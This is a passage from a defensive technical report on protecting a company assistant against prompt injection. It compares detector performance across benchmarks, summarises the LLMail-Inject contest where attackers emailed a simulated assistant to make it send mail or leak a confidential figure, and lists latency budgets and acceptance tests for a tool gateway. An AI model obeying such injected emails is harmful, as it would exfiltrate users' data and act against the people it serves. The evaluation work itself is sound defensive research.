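Independent tests show that a detector can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. Liu compared 15 detectors on three benchmarks, setting each threshold to give 1% false positives. PIGuard, whose developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. A newer detector from Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% in AgentDojo and 37.7% in BIPIA. It shared no training data with the benchmarks but had trained on text like an agent's tool outputs. A detector therefore seems to work best on text in the form it trained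 on, so a company should test it on passages exactly as its retriever delivers them.

False-positive rates can mislead in the same way. Shire and Kim found that a detector with an F1 score above 98% on its own kind of test data wrongly flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Those prompts were deliberately difficult, but a company's IT department writes similar text every day.

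### An email assistant under attack

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant public test for the company assistant, a contest in which participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant that could read an inbox and send mail. An attack succeeded only if the email reached the model, escaped detection, and made the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. At the two harder levels, a retriever first had to select the email from a database. At the hardest level, the assistant also had to leak a confidential figure from another email.

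Participants knew which defenses they faced and which stages each email had passed, but they never saw the assistant's output. In two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions. The table shows results from the first round. The second column covers the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, and the third averages all levels and both models. The last column comes from a separate check on 1,000 real business emails.

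| Defense | Teams that succeeded | Average failed tries before first success | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 4.0–5.7% |
| Judging model | 31.8% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All together | 16.6% | – | 10.0% |

TaskTracker checks for changes in a model's internal state that suggest an email has diverted it from the user's task. A few very persistent teams raise the averages in the third column, so a typical successful team needed fewer tries than those averages suggest.

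Fewer than 1% of first-round submissions succeeded, but one team in six eventually defeated all the defenses together at the hardest level. The share of teams that succeeded is a better guide to what a determined attacker can do. Combining defenses clearly helped, but flagging one in ten real emails would be too much for the company.

Different defenses also tended to miss the same attacks. When the organizers replayed the attacks that had triggered the mail tool, the text classifier missed 39.6% and a newer TaskTracker missed 11.9%. If their errors had been independent, 4.7% of the attacks would have evaded both, but 7.6% did.

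Attacks that avoided detection were less effective. Emails that a defense detected would have triggered the mail tool about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for emails that escaped. In the second round, nobody defeated the full set of improved defenses with GPT-4o-mini. The organizers had changed several defenses at once and dropped the levels that used a retriever, so this success can't be credited to any one change.

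The contest models are old. The attacks, replayed without the extra defenses, succeeded 22.8% of the time against GPT-5, which had failed at most 0.2% of the time on standard agent benchmarks. Of 500 new attacks based on the contest's patterns, 2% succeeded against GPT-5.2, although nobody had refined them against that model. Newer models would probably do better still, but the gap between success rates on fixed benchmarks and those of human attackers is a good reason to hire people to test the gateway. The contest tested only whether the assistant sent an email, so it gives no evidence on forged policies or false bank accounts.

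### A delay budget for one question

Suppose the company allows one second for all the checks that run before an employee sees the first word of an answer. The assistant displays the answer as plain text while the model writes it, so checks on links and images don't delay the first word. The figures for sign-in and permissions are assumptions, and those for the filter come from Goehausen and Sousa.

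| Check | Usual delay | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in and question limit | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| Current permissions, five passages at once | 50 ms | 200 ms |
| Passage filter, five passages at once | 60 ms | 612 ms |
| Total before the first word | 120 ms | 832 ms |

A vendor's median delay can be a poor guide to the delay employees experience. Gate's median is only 53 milliseconds, but about 10% of texts need a slower second analysis. If the five passages are independent, 41% of questions (1 − 0.9⁵) include at least one such text and have to wait for it. The slow figure of 612 milliseconds is Gate's 99th percentile for a single text, so Gate finishes checking all five passages within that time for about 95% of questions.

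Scoring 15 candidates in parallel would usually fit the latency budget, but about 79% of questions would take the slow route. Scoring them one after another would take about 1.6 seconds, at Gate's average of 104 milliseconds per candidate.

The company should measure delays on its own equipment. Oblakov and colleagues found median delays from 14 to 243 milliseconds among 15 detectors, and their own detector took 14 or 33 milliseconds depending on how they ran it. Heavy traffic is less of a concern because the assistant retrieves fewer than two passages a second on average over an eight-hour day. Uber's guardrail handled 50 requests a second on one processor, with 99% of them finishing within about 104 milliseconds.

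Tool calls need a separate budget, and one second is enough for both the fixed rules and the language model check that Son measured.

### An acceptance checklist

A reviewer could approve the company assistant's gateway if it meets all of these conditions. The company may reasonably choose different limits, but it should set them before the test.

- The test report states each attacker's access, knowledge, feedback and number of tries.
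- The tool gateway refuses or holds every forbidden action when a script requests it in place of the model.
- In 300 attempts by testers who know the defenses, no private file reaches an outside address.
- Some of the same attacks succeed against an unprotected copy of the assistant.
- At least 95% of the recorded harmless tasks that succeed without the gateway also succeed with it.
- The filter's thresholds are the ones that will run in production, and the report gives the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the expected number of daily alarms for each.
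- The harmless test passages come from the company's own index, and neither they nor the test attacks helped to train or tune the filter.
- The people who review alarms have time to read all of them.
- At least 95% of questions spend less than a second in checks before the first word appears.
- When testers switch off the recipient check, the assistant sends no email.
- A named person repeats the tests after every change of model, corpus or filter, and can stop the release.
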